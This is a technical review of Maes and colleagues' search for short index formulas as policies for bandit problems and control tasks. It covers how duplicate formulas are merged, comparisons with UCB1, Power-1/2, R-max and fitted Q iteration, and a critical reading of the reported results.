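| Bicycle balancing | 132,120 | 34-fold | 1,204,809 | 11-fold |
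| HIV treatment | 40,172 | 138-fold | 798,004 | 23-fold |

Maes and colleagues claimed that the reduction reached three or four orders of magnitude, but the largest in their own counts is 299-fold, or about two and a half orders of magnitude, for Left or Right. The smallest is 8-fold, for bicycle balancing with lookahead and up to five symbols. These figures also include the removal of invalid formulas, which the paper doesn't count separately.

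The reductions are largest without lookahead, because most formulas there omit the action and so give the random policy. With lookahead, many more variables can depend on the action, so fewer formulas give the random policy. Bicycle balancing has nine actions instead of two or four, so two formulas are more likely to lead to different policies.

### Policies that the test wrongly merges

Maes and colleagues acknowledged that a sample of 100 states may not distinguish two nearly identical policies. If two policies pick different actions in 1% of the states in the sampled range, the chance that they agree on all 100 sampled states is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance is about 90% for policies that differ in 0.1% of states and 0.6% for those that differ in 5%.

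The sliding object has such a pair. The formula −|y + v′| gives a policy that pushes against the sign of y + v, the position the object would drift to in ten steps. The formula −|y′ + v′|, which also uses the next position, gives a policy that pushes against the sign of y + 1.1v, the position it would drift to in eleven. The two policies disagree only in a thin wedge of states, about 1.1% of the range that Maes and colleagues sampled, so the test had about a 32% chance of merging them.

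When that happens, the program keeps one formula and never tries the other. On the sliding object the loss is probably small, since the two policies behave almost alike. Skipping one may even save effort, because telling them apart would take many trials. But a reader can't conclude that looking ahead ten steps beat looking ahead eleven, because the program may never have tried eleven.

The program tests the policy of the formula it keeps, so the reported score still belongs to that formula even if a merge was wrong. But a wrong merge can make the search miss a better policy whose formula is just as short or slightly longer.

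The error is more serious when the policies differ in states that are rare in the sample but common in use. In the HIV task, Maes and colleagues drew each of the six state variables uniformly between 1 and 1,000,000. One variable, E, is the concentration of immune cells that attack infected cells. The simulated patient starts with E = 24, but only about 1 in 10,000 sampled states would have E below 100. If two treatment policies differ only when E is below 100, there is about a 99% chance that none of the 100 sampled states will show the difference. Those policies would treat the patient differently from the first day, yet the program would almost certainly try only one of them.

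Using more sample states would have been practical, at least for short formulas. Maes and colleagues reported that building the classes for the sliding object took 4 seconds without lookahead and 11 seconds with it, for formulas of up to five symbols. Ten times as many states would have taken up to two minutes, compared with about an hour for the search with lookahead that followed. This would have cut the chance of missing a difference that appears in 1% of states from 37% to less than 1 in 20,000. But it would also have split the formulas into more classes, each of which would need trials.

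One published result suggests that the program also sometimes failed to merge formulas that lead to the same policy. With lookahead and up to six symbols, the best formula for the sliding object was y′ − |y + v′|. In the problem's equations, y′ is the same for both pushes, so leaving it out gives a five-symbol formula, −|y + v′|, that leads to the same policy. The program should have put both formulas in one class and kept the shorter. Maes and colleagues don't explain why it kept the longer one. Perhaps their simulator computed the next position from the new velocity, in which case y′ would depend slightly on the push.

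### Duplicates in symbolic regression

Most later work on duplicate formulas comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits a set of data. In that field, two formulas are duplicates if they describe the same function once their constants are fitted. This is stricter than leading to the same policy, since r_k and √r_k lead to the same policy but are different functions. The methods below would therefore catch only some of the duplicates in a policy search. But they rely on algebra instead of samples, so they don't discard distinct formulas as long as their rules are correct.

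Kammerer, Kronberger and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Regression by Exhaustive Search*, prevented many duplicates before they arose. Their grammar can produce xy + xz but not x(y + z), so most functions have only one form. A grammar of this kind can't prevent every duplicate, because it expands each symbol without looking at the symbols around it and so can't stop x + y and y + x from both appearing. For the rest they used semantic hashing, which gives each formula a short code number:

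1. The program starts with the variables and constants at the bottom of the tree and gives each a code.
2. It works upwards, combining the code of each operator with the codes of its parts. If the order of the parts doesn't matter, as in a sum, it sorts them first.
3. It flattens nested sums and products and merges repeated terms. For example, c₁x + c₂x becomes a single constant times x.
4. It repeats the simplification until nothing changes, and uses the code of the final formula.

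The program drops any formula, finished or unfinished, whose code is already on the list. Dropping one unfinished formula can keep the program from building many duplicates. *Cluster Analysis of a Symbolic Regression Search Space* (2021) also combines a restricted grammar with hashing.

Kammerer and colleagues noted that their program visits each formula structure only once, so it permanently loses a good formula if it fits the constants badly on that visit. Genetic programming may return to the same structure and fit it better.

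Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, listed every formula of one variable with up to ten symbols. With their operators, there were 5.2 million valid formulas. They used SymPy, a free algebra program, to merge formulas that were the same expression written differently, for example with the terms reordered. They also merged formulas that could be made identical by changing their constants, such as θ₀ + θ₁x and θ₁ + θ₀x. This left 134,234 distinct formulas, a 39-fold reduction.

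Bartlett and colleagues didn't need to find every duplicate, since missing one only adds computing time. Their program fits only one variant from each merged group, because all of them fit the data equally well. They kept the other variants because one of them may be the simpler description when they later weigh accuracy against simplicity. The Liège group kept a single formula per class, so a reader can't choose among equivalent versions.

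### Keeping all equivalent forms at once

When several rewriting rules apply to the same formula, the result can depend on which one the program applies first. For example, expanding a bracket may make one simplification possible and block another. Equality saturation avoids this by adding each new form alongside the old ones instead of replacing them. The program stores these equivalent forms in an e-graph (short for equality graph), which saves space by sharing their common parts. When no rule adds anything new, or when a time limit runs out, the program picks the simplest form as the standard one.

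Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2024), in *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression*, used this method to list all distinct formulas for a grammar much like Bartlett's. They found 80,407 distinct formulas up to length ten, about one for every 50 formulas in the full list. They found 1,083,803 up to length twelve, and the share of duplicates kept growing with length. Producing the list up to length twelve took five to ten hours on one processor core.

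The method still missed some duplicates. Among the five best formulas for each dataset, several pairs differed only in the sign of a constant. Kronberger and colleagues attributed the missed duplicates to the limited number of rounds and to missing rules.

They then measured how often genetic programming revisits equivalent formulas. They ran it 50 times on each of two datasets, one on water friction in rough pipes and one on the motion of galaxies, and reduced every formula it visited to a standard form. Over a whole run, only 10 to 20% of the visited formulas were distinct on the friction data, and about 10% on the galaxy data. When formulas were limited to ten or twelve symbols, around half of those in the friction runs reduced to a constant.

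Kronberger and colleagues compared genetic programming with drawing formulas at random from the list of distinct ones. Genetic programming had to visit roughly ten times as many formulas to succeed as often as random search. The comparison favours random search, because it started with the duplicates already removed and its program fitted each formula's constants much more thoroughly. Genetic programming needed fewer function evaluations in total.

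Two later works build the check into the search. *Equality Graph Assisted Symbolic Regression* (De Franca and Kronberger, 2025) introduces SymRegg, which keeps all visited formulas in an e-graph. SymRegg slightly changes a formula from the graph and checks whether the graph already contains the result or an equivalent formula. If it doesn't, SymRegg adds the new formula and its equivalents. *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) applies a similar check inside genetic programming, so that breeding produces formulas the search hasn't visited.

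It is still unclear whether genetic programming works better without duplicates, and Kronberger and colleagues left the question open. Some researchers argue that duplicates help, because a search that moves by small changes can reach different neighbours from each form of the same formula. The Liège group's 2012 searches worked through a fixed list instead of moving between neighbouring formulas, so duplicates would only have used up trials.

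### Signatures of behaviour

Research on factory scheduling has the closest parallel to the Liège tests. When a machine becomes free, a dispatching rule gives every waiting job a priority, and the machine takes the job with the highest priority. A dispatching rule is therefore an index function with jobs in place of arms. Hildebrandt and Branke (2014), in *On Using Surrogates with Genetic Programming*, pointed out that ranking jobs by 1/PT or by −PT, where PT is processing time, gives the same rule because both put the shortest job first.

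To find such duplicates, they generated 100 jobs with random attributes and treated two rules as identical if both ranked the jobs in the same order. This is the Liège ordering test with 100 points instead of 1,024. It works better for scheduling because every variable in their rules describes a particular job, whereas t is the same for every arm of a bandit.

Hildebrandt and Branke ran genetic programming with and without this test, 100 times each, on a simulated factory with ten machines. With the test, they replaced every duplicate with a new rule before running any simulations. For a population of 500 rules, this required roughly 60 extra rules in a typical generation, and more in the first few. On this problem, removing duplicates helped the search improve faster and end with better rules.

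They also used a finer description of behaviour, which can show that two rules are similar even when they aren't identical. They collected 100 decision situations, each with several waiting jobs, and ranked the jobs in each with a well-known reference rule. For any new rule, they recorded where its chosen job stood in each ranking, and this list of positions is the rule's signature. A rule that picks the reference rule's second choice, then its third, then its first has a signature that starts 2, 3, 1. To predict how well a new rule will do, the program finds the tested rule with the most similar signature and copies its score.

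This let the program discard unpromising rules without simulating them. With duplicates also removed, it matched the final quality of ordinary genetic programming with up to 80% fewer full evaluations. The Liège tests don't use similarity, so a formula that shares 99 of 100 decisions with a very poor one is still evaluated from scratch.

Signatures from situations that occurred in a simulated factory predicted performance much better than signatures from random situations. Maes and colleagues sampled their states evenly across a range, and the HIV example shows how far such states can be from those that occur under a policy. They could have run a few reasonable policies first and sampled from the states that occurred.

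Researchers are still working on such signatures. *Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming with Rank-Based Phenotypic Characterisation for Dynamic Multi-Mode Project Scheduling* (Tian, Mei and Zhang, 2026) applies rank-based signatures to scheduling projects whose tasks compete for limited resources. *Informative Decision Situation Selection for Phenotypic Characterization-Based Surrogate-Assisted Genetic Programming* (Tan, Jin and colleagues) examines how to choose the most informative situations for the signatures of rules that schedule trucks at container terminals.

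The same idea works for policies written as small programs, with conditions and loops in place of formulas. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (Moraes and Lelis, 2024) tests it on MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources, train units and fight. The search improves a program by replacing one part at a time, but many replacements don't change what the program does, for example because the new part is a condition that is never true. When Moraes and Lelis generated 1,000 variants of each of 50 programs, about 19% behaved exactly like the original.

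To reduce this, they built a library of program parts that each behave differently. They took 400 states from real matches, recorded what each part would do in each state, and added a part only if its list of actions was new. Only about 1% of the variants built from this library behaved like the original. With the same number of games, the search then found much stronger policies on five of six maps. On the sixth, a simple policy was already strong, and the difference was not statistically significant.

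Moraes and Lelis also reduced the harm from wrong merges. If 400 states did not distinguish two parts, the library contained only one of them. But the search still took one replacement in five from the full grammar, so the missing part could turn up later, whereas a formula that the Liège tests merged by mistake was never tried.

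## Formulas against numerical parameters on bandit problems

Merging duplicates reduces the computation a search needs, but short formulas are only worth finding if they play well. In 2011 Maes and colleagues tested this on twelve bandit problems whose arms had fixed average payouts. Three problems had two Bernoulli arms, which pay either 0 or 1, with averages of 0.9 and 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.55 and 0.45. Three more used the same pairs of averages but had ten arms, one with the higher average and nine with the lower. The other six had two arms whose payouts followed bell curves, again with the same three pairs of averages. In three of these, the simulator redrew any payout outside the range from 0 to 1.

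Most of the deepest searches ended in one of five formulas, and Maes and colleagues worked out two more by hand from shallower searches. They searched with games of 100 plays but measured regret over 1,000. Before measuring, they fitted the constant C in each formula to the problem, and did the same for most of the published policies. One of those policies was UCB-V, a relative of UCB1 that gives arms with more variable rewards a wider margin.

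| Policy, with fitted constants | 2 arms, 0.9 and 0.6 | 2 arms, 0.55 and 0.45 | 10 arms, 0.9 and 0.6 | 10 arms, 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| UCB-V | 4.6 | 9.5 | 26.3 | 50.8 |
| t_k × (r_k − C) | 1.1 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 38.3 |
| t_k × (r_k − C × σ_k) | 1.1 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 38.1 |
| t_k × (r_k² − C × σ_k) | 1.2 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 39.0 |
| max(r_k, C) | 1.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 | 43.7 |
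| r_k + C/t_k | 2.2 | 7.0 | 18.7 | 45.1 |
| r_k × (r_k − C) | 4.8 | 16.6 | 28.6 | 59.4 |
| σ_k × (σ_k − C) | 14.6 | 47.3 | 60.4 | 88.3 |

Maes and colleagues counted five of the seven formulas as better than every published policy. In their own results, four of the five won on all twelve problems, but the fifth, t_k × (r_k − C × σ_k), lost narrowly to UCB1 and UCB-V on one of the bell-curve problems.

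The last two formulas in the table were the best found in searches on particular problems with 100 plays, but they did badly over 1,000 plays. When the two arms had average rewards of 0.55 and 0.45, σ_k × (σ_k − C) had a regret of 47.3 over 1,000 plays, compared with an expected 50 for picking arms at random.

### A constant that gives away the answer

Fitting the constant to each problem makes some of these formulas look better than they are. The score t_k × (r_k − C) is the total reward from arm k, minus C for every play of it. Suppose the two arms' average rewards are 0.9 and 0.6, and C is 0.75. Each play of the better arm then adds 0.15 to its score on average, and each play of the worse arm subtracts 0.15. The better arm soon has the higher score, and the policy keeps playing it.

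If C is 0.5, both scores tend to rise with every play, so an arm that gets an early lead tends to keep it. In 6% of games, the worse arm wins its first play and the better arm loses its first play. In more than half of those games, the worse arm's score never falls to the better arm's, so the policy never plays the better arm again. These games alone add about 10 to the average regret over 1,000 plays, whereas the total regret with the best constant is 1.1.

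If C is 0.95, both scores tend to fall, and the policy keeps switching to the arm whose score has fallen less. Each play lowers the worse arm's score by 0.35 on average and the better arm's by 0.05, so the policy plays the worse arm about one time in eight. Over 1,000 plays, this reduces the expected total reward by about 37.5 compared with always playing the better arm.

Maes and colleagues found that the best value of C always lay between the average rewards of the best and second-best arms, and that regret rose quickly as C moved away from its best value. But choosing C this way requires already knowing roughly what those average rewards are. No single value suits all twelve problems, since one needs a C between 0.8 and 0.9 and another needs a C between 0.45 and 0.55.

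The formula r_k + C/t_k is much less sensitive. Maes and colleagues reported that with C = 3.5 it always did better than UCB1, even when UCB1's constant was fitted to each problem. A rough calculation shows why one value can work on many problems. The policy stops playing a worse arm once the bonus C/t_k is smaller than the gap between the averages, which takes about C/gap plays. Each of those plays loses an average reward equal to the gap, so the total loss from a worse arm is about C, whatever the size of the gap.

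For two arms with averages of 0.9 and 0.6, this gives a regret of about 3.5, compared with 4.3 for UCB1. With nine worse arms, it gives about 31, compared with 25.0 for fitted UCB1. So the claim that a parameter value of 3.5 always beats UCB1 probably fails on that problem, though 3.5 still looks like a sensible default.

Maes and colleagues concluded that the formulas with the lowest regret were also the ones for which they could find no constant that worked on every problem. They suggested scoring candidates by their worst regret across the problems instead of the average.

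### Power-1 and Power-2

In 2012 Maes and colleagues used random problems with two Bernoulli arms, drawing each arm's average uniformly between 0 and 1, so no constant could encode the averages of particular arms. The policy's designer knows this distribution and the horizon, but not the averages in any one game. They trained on 100 such problems, then played 100 games on each of 10,000 new ones, or a million games per policy.

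The formulas were compared with two numerically parameterised policies, Power-1 and Power-2. Both use the same four quantities: the arm's average reward r_k, the standard deviation σ_k of its rewards, 1/√t_k and √(ln t).

Each feature is a product of powers of these four quantities. In Power-1 each power is 0 or 1, which gives 2⁴ = 16 features, from the constant 1 to the product of all four. In Power-2 each power is 0, 1 or 2, which gives 3⁴ = 81 features. The index is a weighted sum of all the features.

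Only Power-2 includes the 2011 formula r_k + C/t_k, because 1/t_k is the square of 1/√t_k.

### The main comparison

The table gives each policy's average regret over the horizon it was trained for. Despite its name, UCB1-Tuned has no constant to fit.

| Policy | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, C = 2 | 1.07 | 5.57 | 20.1 |
| UCB1-Tuned | 0.75 | 2.28 | 5.43 |
| UCB1, fitted C | 0.74 | 2.05 | 4.91 |
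| Power-1 | 0.72 | 1.84 | 4.04 |
| Power-2 | 0.72 | 1.82 | 3.95 |
| Best formula | 0.72 | 1.85 | 4.16 |
| Second-best formula | 0.72 | 1.92 | 4.29 |

The search returned a different best formula for each horizon:

- 10 plays: √t_k × (r_k − 1/2)
- 100 plays: r_k + 1/(t_k + 1/2)
- 1,000 plays: r_k + 3/(t_k + 2)

Each formula has seven symbols, the most that the search allowed. Over 1,000 plays, the best formula achieved nearly four fifths of Power-2's improvement on fitted UCB1, and over 100 plays, almost nine tenths. Maes and colleagues considered the Power-2 policies extremely hard to interpret. On these problems, a readable policy performs almost as well.

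The largest improvement in the table, though, came from fitting a single number. Changing C from 2 to 0.187 cut UCB1's regret over 1,000 plays from 20.1 to 4.91, and the best formula cut it by only a further 0.75. Always choosing the better arm would earn a reward of about 667 over the same plays, so that further reduction is about 0.1% of the reward.

Maes and colleagues gave no margins of error, and the smallest differences probably mean nothing. For example, UCB1 fitted for 100 plays had a regret of 4.84 over 1,000 plays, slightly better than the 4.91 of UCB1 fitted for 1,000 plays. With only 100 training problems, luck evidently affects which constant scores best.

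Maes and colleagues also counted how many of the 10,000 test problems each policy won against UCB1-Tuned. Over 1,000 plays, Power-1 won 91%, the best formula 88% and fitted UCB1 83%. Over 100 plays, the best formula won 77% and fitted UCB1 78%, although the formula had lower average regret. A policy can win more often and still have higher average regret if it loses by larger margins. Maes and colleagues pointed out that the search could have optimized the win rate instead.

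UCB1-Tuned is also not hard to beat for someone who knows the horizon and the type of arm. When Maes and colleagues first trained Power-1 for 100 plays, the program started by drawing 128 sets of weights at random, and at least one of these already beat UCB1-Tuned on new problems. This makes it less surprising that 50 to 80 of the 99,020 candidate formulas beat the published policies.

### When the game lasts longer than expected

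The learned policies depend on the horizon they were trained for. Here is the regret over 1,000 plays for policies trained on games of three lengths.

| Policy | Trained for 10 plays | Trained for 100 plays | Trained for 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1, fitted C | 4.85 | 4.84 | 4.91 |
| Power-1 | 14.0 | 5.64 | 4.04 |
| Power-2 | 15.7 | 5.81 | 3.95 |
| Best formula | 14.7 | 8.46 | 4.16 |
| Second-best formula | 22.8 | 6.83 | 4.29 |

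In games of 1,000 plays, the best formula for 100 plays has twice the regret of the best formula for 1,000 plays. Suppose the better arm has an average reward of 0.9 and the other arm 0.7. In one game in ten, the first play of the better arm gives no reward. The 100-play formula, r_k + 1/(t_k + 1/2), then gives that arm a score of 0.67. If the other arm's score never falls below that, the policy never plays the better arm again. The regret in such a game is about 20 over 100 plays and about 200 over 1,000.

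The 1,000-play formula, r_k + 3/(t_k + 2), gives the better arm a score of 1 after one loss and 0.75 after two. It therefore tends to abandon the better arm only after three straight losses, which happen at the start of one game in 1,000. The extra plays this caution requires are wasted in a short game.

Training a formula for a longer horizon than the one it is tested on does less harm. Over 100 plays, the 1,000-play formula had a regret of 2.31, about the same as UCB1-Tuned. But whenever the training and test horizons differed, both formulas did worse than fitted UCB1, whose best constant hardly changes with the horizon. When the length of the game is unknown, fitting UCB1's constant would therefore work better than using one of these formulas.

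### When the rewards follow another distribution

Maes and colleagues also took policies trained on Bernoulli arms and tested them on arms with bell-curve payouts. They drew each arm's mean and standard deviation uniformly between 0 and 1, and redrew any payout that fell outside that range.

| Policy, same training and test horizon | 10 plays | 100 plays | 1,000 plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB1-Tuned | 1.09 | 6.62 | 37.0 |
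| UCB1, fitted C | 1.05 | 6.06 | 33.0 |
| UCB-V, fitted constants | 1.01 | 5.30 | 27.5 |
| Power-1 | 0.97 | 5.13 | 28.2 |
| Power-2 | 0.97 | 5.03 | 27.3 |
| Best formula | 0.96 | 5.07 | 26.4 |

On these figures, the formulas performed about as well as the Power policies on the new rewards, and slightly better over 1,000 plays. But the way Maes and colleagues seem to have measured regret on these arms is a problem, because redrawing rewards changes an arm's average. With a standard deviation of 0.5, a bell curve with mean 0.9 has an average reward of only 0.61 after redrawing, and one with mean 0.6 has an average of 0.53, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.08.

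In the 2011 experiment, the greedy policy had a reported regret of 94.9 on this pair of arms over 1,000 plays. Always playing the worse arm would give a regret of only 84, so Maes and colleagues appear to have computed regret from the means before redrawing. This didn't change which arm counted as better in 2011, because both arms had the same standard deviation.

In the 2012 test, the arms had different standard deviations. An arm with an original mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an actual mean reward of 0.61, less than that of an arm with an original mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. If the 2012 regrets were also calculated from the original means, a policy that correctly settled on the second arm would add 0.2 to its regret on every play. The reported regrets over 1,000 plays are five to seven times those on Bernoulli arms, which suggests that this happened. The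 test is therefore weak evidence that the policies transfer to other reward distributions.

The test was also fairly easy, because payouts still ranged from 0 to 1 and the arms' averages were still centred on 1/2, which suits the fixed threshold in √t_k × (r_k − 1/2). If payouts ranged from 0 to 100, almost every arm would be above that threshold.

### Limits of the bandit results

All the problems in the 2012 comparison had two arms, and the training and main test problems came from the same known distribution. The winning formula is therefore not guaranteed to do well if the designer is wrong about the number of arms or the spread of their average rewards.

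Testing the winner on new problems prevents luck in training from making its reported regret too low, but it can't show that the search picked the best of the 99,020 candidates.

Maes and colleagues also didn't report the best possible score, so it isn't clear how much the learned policies could still improve. For two Bernoulli arms with uniformly drawn means, a program can compute the optimal policy exactly by working backwards from the last play. Over ten plays, all four learned policies had a regret of 0.72, which may be close to the minimum.

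Maes and colleagues proved no upper bounds on the regret of their learned policies, whereas the published policies have such bounds under certain conditions. For formulas such as r_k + 3/(t_k + 2), a bound that grows with the logarithm of the number of plays seems impossible. An arm's score doesn't change once the policy stops playing it, so in a small share of games the policy plays the worse arm forever, and the average regret eventually grows in proportion to the length of the game.

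### From one state to many

In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the player's action. A bandit is a Markov decision process with a single state, so the player faces the same choice at every play. In *Learning Exploration/Exploitation Strategies for Single Trajectory Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Castronovo, Maes, Fonteneau and Ernst searched for formulas for choosing actions that work well in an unknown Markov decision process on the first and only attempt.

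The generated processes had 20 states and five actions. Each action in each state could lead to two states. On average, one in ten of these moves gave a random reward between 0 and 1, and the rest gave nothing. Each further step multiplied a reward's weight by 0.995, so time lost on exploring was hard to make up later.

As it plays, the program estimates the rewards and the probabilities of each move from what it has seen. It uses these estimates to compute Q, the discounted return expected from taking an action and then acting as well as possible, and V, the highest Q in the current state. A formula could use Q, V, the action's average reward, the number N of times the program had tried the action in that state, the time t and the current discount factor. Castronovo and colleagues allowed formulas of up to five symbols. After merging, 3,834 candidates remained, and the search ran one million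 trials.

Castronovo and the others compared the winners with two standard methods. Epsilon-greedy usually takes the action with the highest Q but, with a small probability, picks one at random. R-max assumes that any action it has tried fewer than m times in a state gives the highest possible return, which leads it to try those actions. They tuned both methods on the same kind of process. The best probability for epsilon-greedy was zero, which makes it the greedy policy, and the best m for R-max was 1, the least exploration it allows.

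| Strategy | Average return on 2,000 new processes |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy, given the true process | 65.3 |
| N × Q − N | 30.3 |
| R-max | 27.7 |
| max(1, N × Q) | 22.6 |
| Q (greedy) | 20.0 |
| min(discount factor, Q − V) | 19.4 |
| min(average reward, Q − V) | 19.4 |
| Random actions | 10.1 |

The best formula earned 9% more than R-max. It equals N × (Q − 1), and Castronovo and colleagues noticed that it has the same form as t_k × (r_k − C), the 2011 formula that was very sensitive to its constant. They left explaining why it works to later research. They didn't test larger or smaller rewards, which would change Q but not the 1.

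The formula beat R-max on processes with 20 to 50 states, but not on those with 10. As the number of states increased, R-max fell to about the level of the greedy policy, while the formula stayed clearly above that level.

The last two formulas in the table are equivalent to the greedy policy. V is the highest Q in the state, so Q − V is never positive, and the discount factor and the average reward are never negative. The minimum is therefore always Q − V, which ranks the actions as Q does. So three of the five best strategies were the same policy, and the difference between 19.4 and 20.0 must come from chance or rounding. The lead of 2.6 over R-max is about four times that difference.

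### From formulas to neural networks

One reviewer, whose comments Castronovo printed in his thesis, raised a more serious objection. The formula search had learned from a known distribution of processes, but R-max and epsilon-greedy had used that distribution only to set one number each. Bayesian reinforcement learning methods can use all of it as their prior, the probability distribution over possible processes that they start from and update after every step. The reviewer considered these methods the fair comparison, and the paper didn't include any.

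Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues (2015) then built a common test for such methods in *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. They included the formula search as OPPS (Offline Prior-based Policy Search) among seven algorithms. They objected that researchers usually tested Bayesian methods on a few fixed processes known in advance, which makes it easy to fit a method to them. Their benchmark instead draws the test processes at random.

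The benchmark has three test problems, each with two priors. Each algorithm trains on a prior, which may not match the distribution of the test processes. A mismatch creates the same kind of difficulty as the wrong horizon or the wrong reward distribution did for the bandit formulas.

The benchmark also measures computing time before the first decision separately from time per decision, which matters for OPPS because it searches before play starts. For any pair of time limits, Castronovo and colleagues select the best version of each algorithm that meets both limits, then list the algorithms that are statistically tied for first.

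Castronovo later developed a second method, ANN-BRL, which uses artificial neural networks, and presented it alongside OPPS in his 2016 doctoral thesis, *Offline Policy-search in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*. He had already described the drawbacks of formula search in his 2012 master's thesis. The search needs a finite list of strategies, and its computing time can become prohibitive with larger processes, longer formulas or a discount factor closer to 1. He suggested trying infinite families of strategies, or a completely new type.

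A neural network doesn't need a list of candidate formulas, because training can adjust its weights continuously. But the strategy it learns is again a long list of numbers that people can't read. Castronovo, François-Lavet, Fonteneau and colleagues (2017) tested OPPS and other algorithms in *Approximate Bayes Optimal Policy Search using Neural Networks*.

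## Short formulas on six control tasks

On two-armed bandits, formulas of seven symbols did almost as well as policies with up to 81 learned weights. Control problems are harder in one respect, because each action changes the state the policy faces next, so a poor choice can do damage much later. In 2012, Maes and colleagues searched for formulas for six standard control tasks. They chose the tasks before seeing any results and dropped none afterwards.

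- Linear Point is the sliding object from earlier sections.
- In Left or Right, a point moves along a line from 0 to 10, partly at random. It earns 100 for leaving at the right end and 50 for leaving at the left.
- In Car on the Hill, a car must reach the top of a hill quickly without rolling back too far or going too fast.
- In Acrobot, a motor at the middle joint of a two-part pendulum must swing it upright.
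- In Bicycle balancing, a rider leans and turns the handlebars to avoid falling.
- In HIV treatment, a doctor decides every five days which of two drugs, if any, a simulated patient takes.

The tasks have between one and six state variables, and between two and nine actions.

Maes and colleagues ran four searches on each task, limiting formulas to five or six symbols, with and without one-step lookahead. Lookahead lets a formula use the simulated reward and next state of each action. Each search had one million trials at five symbols and ten million at six. They then tested the best formula from each search by running it 10,000 times from each of a fixed set of starting states. The car task had 289 starting states, and the HIV task had a single patient.

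### The two rival methods

The first baseline was a planner that searches to depth ten. Before each decision, it simulates every possible sequence of ten actions, adds up the discounted rewards for each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. There are 1,024 sequences when a task has two actions, but about 3.5 billion for the bicycle, which has nine. This is presumably why Maes and colleagues gave no depth-ten score for the bicycle.

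The second was fitted Q iteration, which learns from a fixed set of recorded steps. Each record contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The program works in rounds:

1. It fits a model that predicts the reward from the state and the action.
2. For each record, it takes the reward and adds the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current model.
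3. It fits a new model to these totals and returns to step 2.

Each round takes one more future step into account. In the car task, reaching the top earns a reward of 1, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.95. After the first round, the model predicts a value of about 1 for the final step, and after the second, about 0.95 for the step before it. After the last round, the policy takes the action with the highest predicted value.

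Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, got their best results by averaging 50 large decision trees, which produces a policy nobody can read. Maes and colleagues noted in their slides that the tree-based policy for HIV treatment took up 2 GB of memory.

The table compares these methods with the best formula of up to six symbols. All the best formulas came from searches with lookahead. Higher scores are better.

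| Task | Random actions | Planning to depth ten | Fitted Q iteration | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Point | 3.881 | 5.622 | not reported | 5.642 |
| Left or Right | 36.03 | 60.45 | 64.3 | 64.32 |
| Car on the Hill | −0.387 | −0.116 | 0.29 | 0.282 |
| Acrobot | 0.000127 | 0.000127 | 0.0447 | 0.0157 |
| Bicycle balancing | −0.17 | not reported | 0 | 0 |
| HIV treatment | 2.193 million | 3.023 billion | 4.16 billion | 3.744 billion |

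### How strong was the planner?

Maes and colleagues wrote that with six symbols, the formulas beat depth-ten planning on all six tasks, both with and without lookahead. Their results contradict this for HIV treatment, where the best formula without lookahead scored 5.217 million and the planner scored about 580 times as much. The bicycle task had no planning score for comparison. The weaker claim in the slides, that at least one formula beat the planner on every task, holds for the five tasks with a planning score.

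The planner ignores any reward more than ten steps away, so the small formulas' wins over its large search trees are less impressive than Maes and colleagues found them. On the acrobot, the reward is zero until the pendulum is almost upright, so from most states all 1,024 action sequences earn nothing and the planner does no better than random. Even on Linear Point, where every step can earn a reward, Maes and colleagues' tuned planner had already beaten this kind of planner with a fraction of the computation.

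The planner also seems to have handled ties badly. On the bicycle, it scored −0.359 when planning one step ahead and −0.358 when planning five, both about twice as bad as random actions. A one-step planner that broke ties at random would act randomly until a fall was one step away, then avoid the fall if it could, so it should do at least as well as random actions. The low scores suggest that the planner always took the same action when several were tied.

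### How fair was the comparison with fitted Q iteration?

Fitted Q iteration scored higher than the short formulas on three of the five tasks for which Maes and colleagues listed its score, and tied with them on the other two. Its lead was small on the car, 11% on HIV treatment and nearly threefold on the acrobot.

The tie on the bicycle task is less certain than it looks. The only reward is −1 for falling, so 0 is the best possible score, and Maes and colleagues called their two lookahead formulas optimal. But each step before a fall multiplies the penalty by 0.98, so a fall after ten seconds (1,000 steps) lowers the score by only about two billionths of a point. A policy that always fell at that point would also score 0 after rounding.

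Ernst and colleagues had run into this problem when some of their intermediate policies scored very close to 0 yet crashed on all 90 test rides. So they also counted the rides that lasted the full 500 seconds, and their best method eventually completed all 90. Maes and colleagues reported no such count for their formulas. Without lookahead, their best formula scored −0.00036, the same score as a policy that falls after about four seconds on every ride.

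The formula search also had far more data than fitted Q iteration. Fitted Q iteration learned the car task from 58,090 recorded steps, only 18 of which ended at the top of the hill. For HIV treatment, *Clinical data based optimal STI strategies for HIV* (Ernst, Stan and colleagues, 2006) used 60,000 steps from 300 simulated patients. The formula search could run the simulator as often as necessary. At six symbols, it ran ten million HIV trials of 300 decisions each, for a total of three billion decisions, 50,000 times as many as fitted Q iteration used.

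Maes and colleagues acknowledged this difference and thought that more simulation might improve fitted Q iteration slightly. On the car, more data raised the score of the same version of the method from 0.12 with 100 recorded runs to 0.25 with 300 and 0.29 with 1,000. Ernst and colleagues calculated that a perfect policy would score 0.360, so both fitted Q iteration and the formula still had room to improve.

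The results also depended on how the data were collected. On the acrobot, fitted Q iteration scored 0.0447 when it gathered most of its data with its own improving policy. With data from random actions, it scored 0.0107, less than the formula's 0.0157. Only 21 of the 2,000 random runs reached the goal.

The lookahead formulas could also use the simulator at every decision, while a policy from fitted Q iteration needs only the current state. When neither method may use a simulator to decide, fitted Q iteration scores higher on all five tasks, though only by 0.02 on Left or Right. It scores 0.29 on the car, against 0.174 for the formula, and about 190 times the formula's score on the acrobot.

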